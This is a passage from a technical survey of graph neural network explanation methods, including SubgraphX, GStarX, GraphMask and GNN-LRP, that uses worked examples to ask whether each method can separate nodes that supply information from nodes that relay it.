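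On 50 molecules, SubgraphX had a fidelity of 0.55 and GNNExplainer 0.19, but SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule and GNNExplainer 16. SubgraphX also had higher fidelity than the alternatives in five of six experiments across several datasets. These results support using it to find important groups of nodes, but they can't show that every node in a group supplied information rather than only passing messages on.

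### Should an explanation be connected?

Yuan and colleagues require connected subgraphs because separate nodes are hard for people to understand. *GISExplainer* (2024) goes further and warns that disconnected explanations may be unfaithful to the model. It adds a connectivity check to the Shapley calculation, which also saves time by skipping disconnected sets of edges.

Readability is a reasonable concern, because if an investigator sees A and C marked with no link between them, it isn't obvious how one could have affected the other. But Yuan and colleagues' evidence consists of example pictures and fidelity scores, and neither measures how well people understand an explanation.

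The other argument is that messages need a route. This is convincing when the target is a single node and the test deletes everything outside the explanation, because without a route a distant source could not reach the target. When the test blanks features and leaves the graph in place, as in SubgraphX, the route exists whether or not the explanation includes it. A prediction for a whole graph doesn't need a route between sources either, since the readout uses every node's final state. Ying and colleagues recognise that GNNExplainer's explanations of whole graphs need not be connected.

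*GStarX* gives an example from sentiment analysis, where each word is a node and edges follow the grammar. In the sentence "the title's lameness should clue you in on how bad the movie is", the negative words are "lameness" and "bad". SubgraphX has to include at least three neutral words to connect them. GStarX scores words individually and selects the highest-scoring ones, so it can mark only the two negative words.

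A second example is a molecule with two NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutations. SubgraphX could include only one of the groups. GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms, and the network was more confident in its prediction given those atoms alone than given the whole molecule or both complete groups. *GStarX* concludes that the network needs only the oxygen to recognise such a molecule. That may be true, but isolated atoms have no neighbours, and deleting the rest of a molecule can change the coefficients on what remains, so the result doesn't establish that nitrogen played no part when the molecule was intact.

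### A score that uses the graph's structure

Although GStarX can leave out connecting nodes, its scores give credit for connecting. It uses the HN value, named after Hamiache and Navarro. The calculation starts with the surplus that a group of nodes $S$ gains by cooperating with a neighbour $j$:

$$p(j,S)=\nu(S\cup\{j\})-\nu(S)-\nu(\{j\}).$$

$\nu(S)$ is the predicted probability when the network sees only the nodes in $S$ and the edges among them, minus the average prediction over the dataset. Each step adds a small fraction of a connected group's surpluses with all its neighbours to that group's value, and gives a disconnected group the sum of its connected parts' values. Repeating this step makes the values converge, and a node's final value is its score.

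Under the HN value, as under the Myerson value, A and C can't cooperate in the row A–B–C when B is absent. The Shapley value gives that case a weight of 1/6. *GStarX* uses the same idea to explain why "good" should count as positive in a review that calls a film "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". The pair "not" and "good" shouldn't lower the score of "good" unless "bad", which connects them, is also present.

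In the earlier example, B connects A and C, and the output is 5 only if A and C are both present. The Myerson value gives each of the three nodes 1.67. The HN value gives 2.5 to B and 1.25 each to A and C, so B gets twice as much credit as either source even though its own features contribute nothing to the output.

The scores would be the same if B supplied 2.5, A and C supplied 1.25 each, and no node depended on another. Taking the graph's structure into account therefore changes how much credit a relay gets, but it doesn't distinguish credit for relaying from credit for being a source.

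In a comparison on six datasets, GStarX had the best combined fidelity score on four, with an average of 0.573 against 0.557 for SubgraphX. The score is higher when removing the explanation changes the prediction and keeping only the explanation preserves it. The difference is small, and because the two methods also score nodes differently, the comparison can't show how much the connectedness rule matters.

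Other methods allow disconnected explanations too. Yuan and colleagues note that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which trains a separate model to predict important edges, don't guarantee connected results. But both select edges, so they can't mark a node without also marking a neighbour. Methods that score individual nodes, including the gradient methods above and the Shapley-based GraphSVX, can select any set of nodes.

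Leaving out the connecting nodes makes the sources easier to see, but it hides the difference between a relay and a node that did nothing. An explanation could instead keep the connecting nodes and mark them differently from the sources. For a subgraph that SubgraphX has already found, blanking each node's features in turn would take little compute and give a first check on which nodes supplied information. Because this tests one node at a time, it could miss sources that duplicate each other.

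## Scoring each edge separately at each layer

Scoring each edge separately at each layer can tell a node's own record apart from the mixture it sends later, which a mask with one value per edge can't do. Take the two-layer plain-sum network on A–B–C again, with features of 5, 2 and 1 and C as the target. The layer edges contribute these amounts to the output of 11:

| Edge | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
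| A → B | 5 | 0 |
| B → B | 2 | 0 |
| B → C | 2 | 8 |
| C → B | 1 | 0 |
| C → C | 1 | 3 |

The edge B → C scores 2 in the first layer, where B sends its own features. It scores 8 in the second layer, but only 2 of that comes from B's own features. Removing the edge from both layers would give the two messages a single score of 10.

### Gradients and removal

To calculate scores like these, He and colleagues give each layer edge a weight $\omega_{uv}^{(l)}$, which is 1 in the original network, and take the derivative of the output with respect to it:

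$$C^{(l)}(u,v)=\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \omega_{uv}^{(l)}}=\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_v^{(l)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_v^{(l)}}{\partial h_u^{(l-1)}}\cdot h_u^{(l-1)}.$$

From right to left, the factors are the sender's state, that state's effect on the receiver, and the receiver's effect on the target. For B → C in the second layer, they are 8, 1 and 1. For A → B in the second layer, the receiver's effect on the target is 0, because B's final state never reaches C.

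Each column of the table adds up to 11, so each satisfies the completeness property mentioned earlier. In a linear network, the output changes linearly as one layer edge's weight falls from 1 to 0, so the gradient equals the drop in output from removing that layer edge, a test known as occlusion.

A weight shared between layers doesn't have this property. If C's self-loop has weight $m$ in both layers, the output is $8+2m+m^2$. The gradient at $m=1$ is 4, but removing the self-loop lowers the output by only 3. With separate weights, the scores are 1 and 3, and each equals the drop in output when the self-loop is removed from that layer alone.

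Removing several edges from the same layer lowers the output by the sum of their scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way. Suppose removing A → B from the first layer lowers the output by 5, and removing B → C from the second lowers it by 8. Removing both lowers it by 8, not 13, because A's contribution of 5 passes through both edges and is already included in the 8.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every message in one layer doubles the output, so the gradients in that layer still add up to the output. He and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about such networks when they write that completeness no longer holds once the network has nonlinear functions. However, a message's gradient does not always equal the effect of removing that message. In the earlier ReLU example, where B's feature of −7 blocks everything, all the gradients are 0. Removing B's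 first-layer message to itself raises the output from 0 to 6, and removing its first-layer message to C raises it from 0 to 1, so layerwise removal finds a gate node that the gradients miss.

Cases like this didn't seem to dominate in He and colleagues' experiments. They compared the two sets of scores in the four-layer ReLU network for the infection task and found them very similar in every layer. They also took the results for GCN, GAT and GIN models on their eight real datasets as support for the theory. This agreement is useful because one backward pass gives all the gradients, while occlusion needs a separate run for each layer edge. But they reported average cosine similarities, which ignore the overall size of the scores and could easily hide a few gates. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either one identifies relays correctly.

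### How GraphMask chooses messages to drop

Removing one message at a time doesn't show which messages together would be enough for the network to make the same prediction. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, search for such a set with GraphMask, which tries to drop as many messages as it can without changing the network's predictions.

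GraphMask puts a gate $z_{uv}^{(l)}$ on every message in every layer. (These gates belong to the explanation method and have nothing to do with gate nodes.) It replaces the message $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ with

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(l)}=z_{uv}^{(l)}\,m_{uv}^{(l)}+\big(1-z_{uv}^{(l)}\big)\,b^{(l)}.$$

A gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with a baseline $b^{(l)}$. GraphMask learns one baseline per layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer replacing messages to deleting edges because a network trained on well-connected nodes may become unstable when nodes lose most of their edges. Some messages may matter only because they add to the number of neighbours.

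GraphMask masks the messages and leaves the graph's structure alone, as Di Mauro and colleagues did for their message ranking.

It learns by solving a constrained problem over many graphs:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\pi,b}\;\sum_{G}\left[\sum_{l,(u,v)}\mathbf 1\big[z_{uv}^{(l)}\neq0\big]+\lambda\,(D_G-\beta)\right].$$

The first term counts the messages that GraphMask keeps. $D_G$ measures how far the masked network's output for graph $G$ is from the original output, and $\beta$ is the largest difference the researchers accept, which they set to 0.03. If $D_G$ exceeds $\beta$, $\lambda$ grows until the penalty for changing the predictions outweighs the penalty for keeping extra messages.

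The number of nonzero gates has no useful gradient, so during training GraphMask draws each gate at random from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones but still allows gradient descent. A message's score is the probability that its gate is not zero. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments, these probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1.

GraphMask doesn't choose the gates separately for each graph. A small neural network with parameters $\pi$ predicts them:

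$$z_{uv}^{(l)}=g_\pi\big(h_u^{(l-1)},\,h_v^{(l-1)},\,m_{uv}^{(l)}\big).$$

This predictor learns from many graphs and then explains graphs it has not seen. Its inputs are limited to what the original network had when it computed the message, so it can't use later layers or the final prediction. This restriction guards against what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias, where a search finds a tiny set of messages that happens to give the right answer even though the network relied on many more.

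To explain a new graph, GraphMask runs the original network to get the gates, then runs it again with the masked messages, so later layers work with the altered states. A message B sends in the second layer contains only what the first-layer gates let through, plus any baselines.

### Tests on coloured edges and on text

Schlichtkrull and colleagues first tested GraphMask on star graphs with 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges. A one-layer network predicted whether the centre had more edges of one specified colour than of another, and its predictions were always correct. This required counting the edges of both colours, so a faithful explanation should keep all of those edges and drop the rest.

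| Method | Share of kept edges that were relevant | Share of relevant edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest removable set | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask without the shared predictor | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask | 98.8% | 100% |

The first three methods work on one graph at a time. When the first colour is more common, a single edge of that colour is enough to produce the right answer, so these methods tend to discard all the other edges. When it isn't, they can discard every edge.

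The shared predictor should also help with relays that can replace each other. In the earlier network that takes maximums, B and D send C identical messages from identical states, so the predictor must treat them alike. Dropping both would change the output unless the baseline compensated for their loss, so GraphMask would normally keep both. The drawback is that the predictor must also treat two identical messages alike when only one of them has a route to the target.

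For a more realistic test, Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a three-layer network that answers questions from a set of documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities, and its edges connect mentions that, for example, match or appear in the same document. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy to 55.2%. The choice of edges to keep was fairly consistent across five runs with different random seeds (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

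The methods disagreed sharply about the layers:

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GraphMask's total score | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Share of GNNExplainer's total score | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Share of Integrated Gradients' total score | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy without that layer's edges | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

GNNExplainer mostly kept top-layer edges next to the predicted answer, another case of hindsight bias. Integrated Gradients undervalues long routes because it opens all the gates gradually and at the same time. When the gates are half open, only a quarter of A's 5 gets through two of them. In the A–B–C network with no gates on the self-loops, Integrated Gradients would give 2.5 to each of the two edges that carry A's 5, but the full 2 to B's first-layer message to C.

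Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a layer's share of the score should ideally reflect its importance. This is doubtful as a general rule, because both layers in the linear example contribute 11. Still, an explanation that leaves the bottom layer almost empty is hard to believe when removing that layer lowers accuracy by 26 points.

They also dropped every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, and accuracy was still 45.2%, well above the 33.1% they got by removing the bottom layer alone. This suggests that the baselines contribute a lot to accuracy, presumably by filling in for the missing messages.

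About 52% of the routes formed by the retained edges began in the bottom layer with an edge between two mentions that had no other connection, followed by two edges for matching text or a shared document. The retained edges connected the query to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, so such a connection does little to distinguish the answer. The network seems to have passed evidence to the wrong candidates as well.

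The second language task was to find the words that fill particular roles for a verb or noun, such as who did something and to whom. The nodes were words, and the edges came from the sentence's grammar. In a two-layer network, GraphMask kept 16% of the messages, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.8 to 83.1. In a one-layer network that also processed the words in order, it kept 4%, and F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.6.

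In the two-layer network, two-edge paths between a verb and the word filling its role are the most informative about relays. GraphMask kept both edges on only 19% of these paths and exactly one edge on 74%. For nouns, it kept both on 45%. The word in the middle can relay information along such a path only if both edges are kept, in the right order of layers, so 19% and 45% are upper limits on how often this happened. Many paths that look like chains of relays in the grammar were probably not used that way.

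The one-layer network had built-in gates that scale each message, but their values weren't reliable explanations, because the network still needed some of the messages with low values. Dropping the messages with unusually low gate values removed 42% of the edges and lowered the F1 score by 16.1%.

### Explaining what a hidden layer has picked up

A layerwise calculation can stop at any hidden state. If the target is B's state after the first layer, the messages into B contribute 5, 2 and 1 to its value of 8. This explains B's state at that layer, but it can't show how later layers used it.

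*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIDE-GNN, a method that looks for patterns in the hidden states themselves. It records which positions in each node's state are active, meaning above zero, at each layer. Each rule pairs a set of positions that are active together with the class that the network predicts. The search favors short rules that are hard to predict from the rules already found and that occur more often in one predicted class than in the other.

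They applied INSIDE-GNN to three-layer GCNs trained on six graph-classification datasets. To check how much the rules captured, they counted the nodes that matched each rule in each graph and trained a decision tree on those counts. The tree reproduced 86% to 98% of the network's predictions on test graphs.

In one synthetic dataset, the network had to distinguish graphs containing a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) from graphs containing a ring of five nodes. One third-layer rule matched nodes in 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and in 16 of the others. The matching nodes were the bottom corners of the house, which have two neighbours and belong to no triangle, but have one neighbour that does.

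The nodes in this dataset have no labels, so a corner's state could reflect the roof's triangle only through messages it had received. The rule identifies where that information had arrived by the third layer, but not which nodes supplied it or passed it on. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe a matching node by its surroundings, out to as many hops as the layer can reach. This description shows where those nodes could be, but doesn't distinguish the ones that supplied the information from the ones that only passed it on.

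They also turned the rules into masks. On molecules from Mutagenicity, removing ten edges chosen by INSIDE-GNN changed 60% of the predictions, against 40% for GNNExplainer. But for each graph, they had picked the rule whose mask scored best on this measure. When they kept only the ten chosen edges, INSIDE-GNN did worse, changing 43.5% of the predictions against 34.3% for GNNExplainer.

More recent work uses tools from research on the inner workings of other neural networks. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to node states in a middle layer of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. A sparse autoencoder approximates each state as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each vector. Even if a vector represents something recognisable, such as a storm, finding it in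 a node's state doesn't show whether it came from that node's own weather data or from a neighbour's message.

*MINAR* (2026) applies circuit discovery to GNNs trained to carry out algorithms. Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour. One such algorithmic task is finding shortest paths, where nodes have to pass on what they receive, so these tasks could be useful for studying relays.

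### Reading a relay from the layers

If B's feature is 0, a layerwise mask can identify B as a pure relay by keeping A → B in the first layer and B → C in the second, while dropping the messages B sends to itself and to C in the first layer.

Layerwise scores can also show how much B contributes as a source and as a relay. Everything B supplies must leave in a first-layer message, so in a linear network its source contribution is the sum of the first-layer scores of all the edges out of B, 2 + 2 = 4. In a two-layer network, its relay contribution is the sum of the first-layer scores of the edges into B from other nodes, 5 + 1 = 6.

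This only works if B's message to itself has a gate. GIN adds a node's own state in its update step, so a mask that covers only messages between neighbours cannot remove B's own record from B's state.

The baseline can also be misleading. If GraphMask learned a first-layer baseline of 2, replacing all of B's own messages with it could leave everything unchanged. B would then look like a pure relay, although it supplies 4 when the blank value is 0.

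With a third layer, B's own record can come back to it from A. Blocking B's incoming messages had the same problem. Of the 7 records that A sends B in the second layer, 2 are B's own, so an incoming edge that the mask keeps may carry B's own information as well as other nodes'.

Even exact scores can leave the routes unclear. Suppose A and B each have a record of 4. After the first layer, B's state holds A's record as its first number and B's own record as its second. In the second layer, B sends the first number to X and the second to Y, along two types of edge that each have their own learned weights. In the third layer, X and Y pass what they received to the target, whose output is 8.

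In this network, B relays A's record through X and sends its own through Y. If training had swapped the weights of the two edge types, A's record would go through Y and B's through X. Every layer edge that carries anything scores 4 in both networks, so we can't tell from the scores which incoming message B sent out along which edge.

Removing edges in pairs can answer this. Removing either A → B from the first layer or B → X from the second lowers the output by 4. In the first network, removing both also lowers it by 4, because A's record crosses both edges. In the swapped network, removing both lowers it by 8. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with depth. In a network with gate nodes, a combined drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops could also mean that one message changed the effect of the other. *FlowX* (2022) instead scores whole message flows first, then adds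 up the scores of the flows that share a layer edge.

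## Scoring whole walks through the graph

In the last example, the two networks had the same score on every layer edge, although A's record reached the target through X and B's through Y in the first network, and the other way round in the second. Their scores for whole walks differ. In the first network, the walks A → B → X → target and B → B → Y → target each score 4. In the second, the walks A → B → Y → target and B → B → X → target each score 4 instead. GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculates such scores for trained networks with ReLUs and many numbers per node.

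### Why the expansion needs one order per layer

Many attribution methods rely on a first-order Taylor expansion, which has one term per input. This suits node features, which enter the network once. The graph enters again at every layer, so the edges' weights multiply one another. Suppose each edge of A–B–C has a weight $\lambda$ that both directions and both layers share. With features of 5, 2 and 1, the output at C is

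$$z_C=5\lambda_{AB}\lambda_{BC}+2\lambda_{BB}\lambda_{BC}+\lambda_{BC}^2+2\lambda_{BC}\lambda_{CC}+\lambda_{CC}^2.$$

Each term contains two weights because the network has two layers. With all weights equal to 1, multiplying each edge's weight by its gradient gives 11 for B–C, 5 for A–B, 4 for C's self-loop and 2 for B's. These scores add up to 22, twice the output. A second-order expansion keeps the five products separate, and they add up to the output, 11.

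For an $L$-layer network, Schnake and colleagues therefore expand to order $L$. Each term belongs to a bag $\mathcal B$ of $L$ edges, in which an edge may appear more than once:

$$R_{\mathcal B}=\frac{1}{\alpha_{\mathcal B}!}\,\frac{\partial^L f}{\partial\lambda_{e_1}\cdots\partial\lambda_{e_L}}\;\lambda_{e_1}\cdots\lambda_{e_L}.$$

The factor $\alpha_{\mathcal B}!$ corrects for repeated edges. It is 2 for the bag that contains B–C twice, for example.

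These scores add up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without bias terms. This is because multiplying all the edge weights by the same positive number leaves the same units active, so as the weights are scaled this way, the output is a polynomial whose terms all have degree $L$. Schnake and colleagues expand it around a graph whose edge weights are close to zero. The terms of order below $L$ then vanish, and the derivatives of order above $L$ are zero.

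A walk records the order of its edges, which a bag leaves out. If the target is a prediction for the whole graph, A → B → C and C → B → A are different walks with the same bag, even though A is the source in one and C in the other.

### One score per walk

Calculating high-order derivatives directly would be impractical for a large network. Schnake and colleagues prove that a series of first-order steps gives the same result, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time. For a walk $u\to v\to t$ in a two-layer network, the steps are

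$$R_{vt}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\lambda^{(2)}_{vt}}\,\lambda^{(2)}_{vt},\qquad R_{uvt}=\frac{\partial R_{vt}}{\partial\lambda^{(1)}_{uv}}\,\lambda^{(1)}_{uv}.$$

In the A–B–C network, the first step gives B → C a score of 8, the same as its layerwise score. The second step treats that 8 as a new output to explain and divides it into 5 for A → B → C, 2 for B → B → C and 1 for C → B → C. A layerwise method stops after the first step, so it can't connect B's incoming messages to its outgoing ones.

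Schnake and colleagues call this version GNN-GI, because each step multiplies a gradient by an input. They use it mainly as a baseline. Its gradients are noisy in deep networks, and its scores may not add up to the output when units have biases.

GNN-LRP keeps the nested steps but replaces the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. For a GCN, the relevance that passes from unit $k$ of node $v$ back to unit $i$ of its neighbour $u$ is

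$$R_{u_i v\cdots}=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_{uv}\,h_{u,i}\,w^{\wedge}_{ik}}{\sum_{u',i'}\lambda_{u'v}\,h_{u',i'}\,w^{\wedge}_{i'k}}\;R_{v_k\cdots},\qquad w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w).$$

Here $h_{u,i}$ is the value of the sender's unit, $w_{ik}$ is the learned weight between the two units, and the dots stand for the rest of the walk. Each sender's unit gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. Summing the result over $i$ at the first layer gives the walk's score. For GIN, ordinary LRP first carries the relevance back through the small neural network inside the layer, and the rule then divides it among the neighbours.

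The parameter $\gamma$ enlarges the positive weights before the rule divides the relevance. In a network without biases, GNN-LRP with $\gamma=0$ gives the same scores as GNN-GI. A larger $\gamma$ makes the scores less noisy by reducing the influence of negative contributions.

The fractions for each receiving unit add up to 1, so each step passes on all the relevance it receives. The walk scores therefore add up to the output, provided no denominator is zero. Suppose a unit receives 5 from A and has a bias of −2, so its value is 3. GNN-GI gives A a score of 5, and GNN-LRP gives it 3. With a bias of +2, GNN-LRP gives A a score of 7, although 2 of that comes from the bias. Schnake and colleagues avoided this in their synthetic experiments by not allowing positive biases.

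The final output can also break the conditions. One of their networks predicted a molecule's dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread, as the length of a vector. Length isn't a linear function of the vector, so they explained the vector's component in the predicted direction instead.

### Reading the two roles off the walks

Schnake and colleagues state that pooling walk scores by first node gives node scores equivalent to those of Pope and colleagues. This pooled score is a node's source contribution under GNN-LRP. Schnake and colleagues don't define a relay score, but we can use the earlier definition of $R(v)$ and pool the scores of walks that pass through a node without starting there. For B in the A–B–C network, the two totals are again 4 and 6.

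The software they describe makes this easy to calculate for two layers. It selects a walk by placing a mask at each layer that lets relevance pass through only one node. Removing a layer's mask adds up the scores of the walks through all the nodes in that layer. With a single mask on B in the middle layer, one backward pass returns the 5 that reached B from A, the 2 from B itself and the 1 from C, so B relayed the 5 and the 1.

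In a network with ReLUs, the totals depend on $\gamma$. Suppose each account has two features, the number of fraud reports against it and the number of identity checks it has passed. The first layer gives reports a weight of 1 and checks a weight of −1, then applies a ReLU, and the second layer takes a plain sum. A has 6 reports, B has passed 4 checks, and C has neither. B's state after the first layer is 6 − 4 = 2, C's is 0, and C's final output is 2. The whole 2 went through B, but the rule divides it differently for different values of $\gamma$:

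| $\gamma$ in the first layer | B's source score | B's relay score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| very large | 0 | 2 |

With $\gamma=0$, B's own record counts strongly against the flag. With a very large $\gamma$, B looks like a pure relay. Blanking B's features raises the output from 2 to 6, which agrees with B's score of −4 at $\gamma=0$. But blanking A lowers the output by only 2, although A's score at $\gamma=0$ is 6. No single value of $\gamma$ matches both effects.

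This is a serious problem for separating the roles, because large values of $\gamma$ are common. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* describes the recommended setting as one that falls from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last. Schnake and colleagues used 2 and 1 for the two layers of their GIN, 3 for a sentiment classifier, and 0.5 or less for an image classifier. They had to use 0 for the chemistry model because of its structure. Relay scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare, and an explanation that reports them should also report $\gamma$.

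### Gates stay hidden

GNN-LRP also treats some quantities as fixed even though the nodes influence them. To justify the rule, Schnake and colleagues write the relevance of each unit as its value times a factor, and assume that the factor stays roughly constant when the states in lower layers change slightly. They then check that the relevance one layer down has the same form, with a factor that includes the ratio of a unit's output to the sum of its reweighted inputs. They argue that this factor depends only weakly on the states because it contains several nested sums.

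The approximation is plausible when many small contributions meet at a unit, but it fails at a gate. In the earlier ReLU example where B blocked everything, every walk scores 0 for any $\gamma$, even though blanking B raises the output to 7.

Attention raises a similar difficulty. Schnake and colleagues don't list GAT among the models suitable for GNN-LRP. A walk decomposition that treated the attention weights as fixed would miss the earlier case in which Q reduced the weight on P's message, because no walk from P passes through Q. Finding gates still requires blanking a node and running the network again.

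### Walks through a hub

In the experiment with featureless graphs described earlier, the walks that passed through or stayed at the hub contributed most to the prediction. The graphs with hubs were 20-node Barabási–Albert graphs, in which each new node connects to one existing node, chosen with probability proportional to its degree. Schnake and colleagues note that, because all features were 1, the first layer essentially computes each node's degree, and the second combines the degrees of neighbouring nodes.

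On the same graph, GNNExplainer's result agreed with GNN-LRP's but was sparser and less detailed, while GNN-GI gave large positive or negative scores to several other regions.

Walks that pass through the hub and walks that stay there represent different roles, but Schnake and colleagues don't report separate totals for them. A star graph shows how the totals might differ. Suppose every feature is 1, each of two layers adds a node's state to its neighbours' states, and the output is the sum of all the final states. With four outer nodes the output is 41, of which the hub supplies 13 and relays 20. With nine outer nodes the output is 136, of which the hub supplies 28 and relays 90. The share it relays rises from 49% to 66%, while the share it supplies falls from 32% to 21%. A trained GIN won't have these exact proportions, but the example suggests that much of a hub's importance can come from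 relaying.

### Adding and removing nodes

For a broader comparison, Schnake and colleagues used node-flipping. In the activation task, they started with an empty graph and repeatedly added the node that, according to the explanation, would raise the output most. In the pruning task, they started with the full graph and removed the nodes predicted to change the output least. They averaged the output, or the change in output, over the sequence, so a good explanation scores high on activation and low on pruning.

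Node-score explanations predict a subgraph's output by adding up the scores of its nodes, while GNN-LRP adds up the scores of only the walks whose edges all lie inside the subgraph. In the A–B–C network, the node scores predict that removing B will lower the output by 4. The walk scores predict a drop of 10, which is correct in a plain-sum network. Methods that account for relaying therefore do better on the test.

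| Task and network | GNN-LRP | LRP node scores | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, GIN on synthetic graphs | 3.92 | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Activation, sentiment GCN | 20.05 | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| Activation, image classifier | 14.04 | 13.18 | 12.03 | – | 7.90 |
| Pruning, GIN on synthetic graphs | 2.85 | 3.20 | 3.22 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Pruning, sentiment GCN | 20.12 | 21.16 | 20.72 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
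| Pruning, image classifier | 6.05 | 6.67 | 7.78 | – | 11.47 |

The most useful comparison is between the first two columns, where GNN-LRP did better in all six rows. The LRP node scores are equivalent to walk scores pooled by first node. Pooling discards where the information went after leaving its source, so the difference should mostly reflect that loss.

Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP systematically the best method in their benchmark. This is slightly too strong, because GNNExplainer did better on activation for the sentiment network, at 20.23 against 20.05. Several other differences between the two methods are also small, and the tables give no estimates of uncertainty. Adding one node at a time can overlook groups of nodes that matter only together, so at regular intervals they chose a node by its individual score instead. This choice could help GNN-LRP.

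Node-flipping can't check how a node's score is divided between its source and relay roles. If B's source score fell by 2 and its relay score rose by 2, the predicted effect of removing B would stay the same.

### What the walks looked like in real tasks

Schnake and colleagues also applied GNN-LRP to SchNet, a network that predicts properties of molecules, using a version with three rounds of message passing. When it predicted the energy of a paracetamol molecule, most of the relevance belonged to walks that stayed at one atom or crossed a single edge. These walks involve at most two atoms, so no third atom passed information between them. For the dipole moment, walks that crossed three edges also contributed, and appeared to dampen the contributions of the one-edge walks.

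They also treated VGG-16, an image classifier, as a network on a grid of positions. For a picture of a teapot, the relevant walks in VGG-16's fourth block of layers moved towards the centres of parts such as the handle and the spout. In the fifth block, they moved towards the centre of the whole teapot. A map of node scores showed which positions mattered at the start of each block, but not where their information went.

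These results are easy to interpret, but they aren't independent evidence that the walks are correct, because nobody knows which routes the networks should have used.

### Totals without listing every walk

The basic version of GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each walk. If every node has five edges and a self-loop, 1,296 walks lead to one target in a four-layer network, and about 60 million in a ten-layer network.

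Schnake and colleagues suggest shortcuts such as grouping nodes into larger regions and then dividing only the most relevant ones. Another is to abandon a partial walk when its score falls below a threshold, but this can miss relevant walks when contributions cancel. In the linear A–B–C network, if B's feature were −6, its state after the first layer would be 0. The partial score for B → C would also be 0, so the search would stop before finding the walks with scores of 5, −6 and 1.

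*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, first published in 2022, shows how to find the total for all the walks inside a subgraph $S$ in a single backward pass. At each layer, the method adds up the relevance arriving from every allowed node before moving to the next layer:

$$r^{(l)}_u=\sum_{v\in S}T^{(l)}_{uv}\,r^{(l+1)}_v.$$

The matrix $T^{(l)}_{uv}$ contains the fractions from the GNN-LRP rule. Walks with the same later steps share the calculation for those steps, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. The same method gives the probability of a set of outcomes in a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. Relevance can be negative, unlike probability, but the sums are still valid.

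This method also makes relay scores practical for deeper networks. To find B's relay score, we can let $S$ contain every node except B and subtract the result from the output. This gives the total for the walks that touch B, and subtracting B's source score leaves the total that B relayed. In the A–B–C network, the only walk that avoids B has a score of 1, so B relayed 11 − 1 − 4 = 6. If the target is the whole graph, the backward pass must allow B in the top layer, because a walk that touches B only at its end doesn't pass through it. The paper proposes the method for scoring subgraphs, and its use for relays follows from the definitions.

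Subgraph totals can be misleading when used to look for sources. The subgraph containing only A and C has a score of 1, although A supplies 5, because A's walk leaves the subgraph at B. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution* also presents a generalised version that gives such walks less weight, depending on how often they step outside. In its experiments, this version ranked nodes better.

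### Searching for the strongest walks

Someone who wants to see individual routes needs the strongest walks rather than a total. *Relevant Walk Search*, first published in 2023, describes a search that finds them by replacing sums with maximums. The search works backwards from the output and stores the best continuation for each possible position, so it avoids comparing complete walks one by one.

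This works exactly for neuron-level walks, which specify a single unit at every node. Their scores are plain products, so the best continuation from a unit doesn't depend on how the walk reached it. Negative factors would reverse the ranking, so the method, EMP-neu, searches for the largest absolute scores and then discards the negative walks. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by where they first differ from the best one and takes the best walk across all the groups. In one test, it found the top 100 walks in 3.4 seconds, while checking every walk took over three hours.

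A walk between nodes combines many neuron-level walks, and its best continuation can depend on which units the earlier part of the walk used. AMP-ave, the node-level version, ignores this dependence when it chooses each step. Ignoring it is safe if the fractions in $T$ are similar for all the receiving units. On four datasets, the average cosine similarity between these columns of fractions and their mean was above 0.8.

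In a comparison with exhaustive search on ten graphs from each dataset, AMP-ave was generally accurate when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2, but inaccurate when $\gamma$ was 0. This makes $\gamma$ hard to choose, because $\gamma=0$ was the setting that measured B's own effect correctly in the example with identity checks.

Finding only the top walks is much faster than scoring every walk. For a small synthetic graph and a three-layer network, finding the top walk took 0.003 seconds, while scoring every walk took 16 seconds. For a graph of 1,000 people and a four-layer network, finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds and finding the top 1,000 took 86 seconds. Scoring every walk in that graph would take an estimated 100 billion seconds or more, which is over 3,000 years.

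He and colleagues point out that AMP-ave is a version of a standard algorithm for finding the best path through a graph without loops. They present their own version, which they describe as exact, with a running time of

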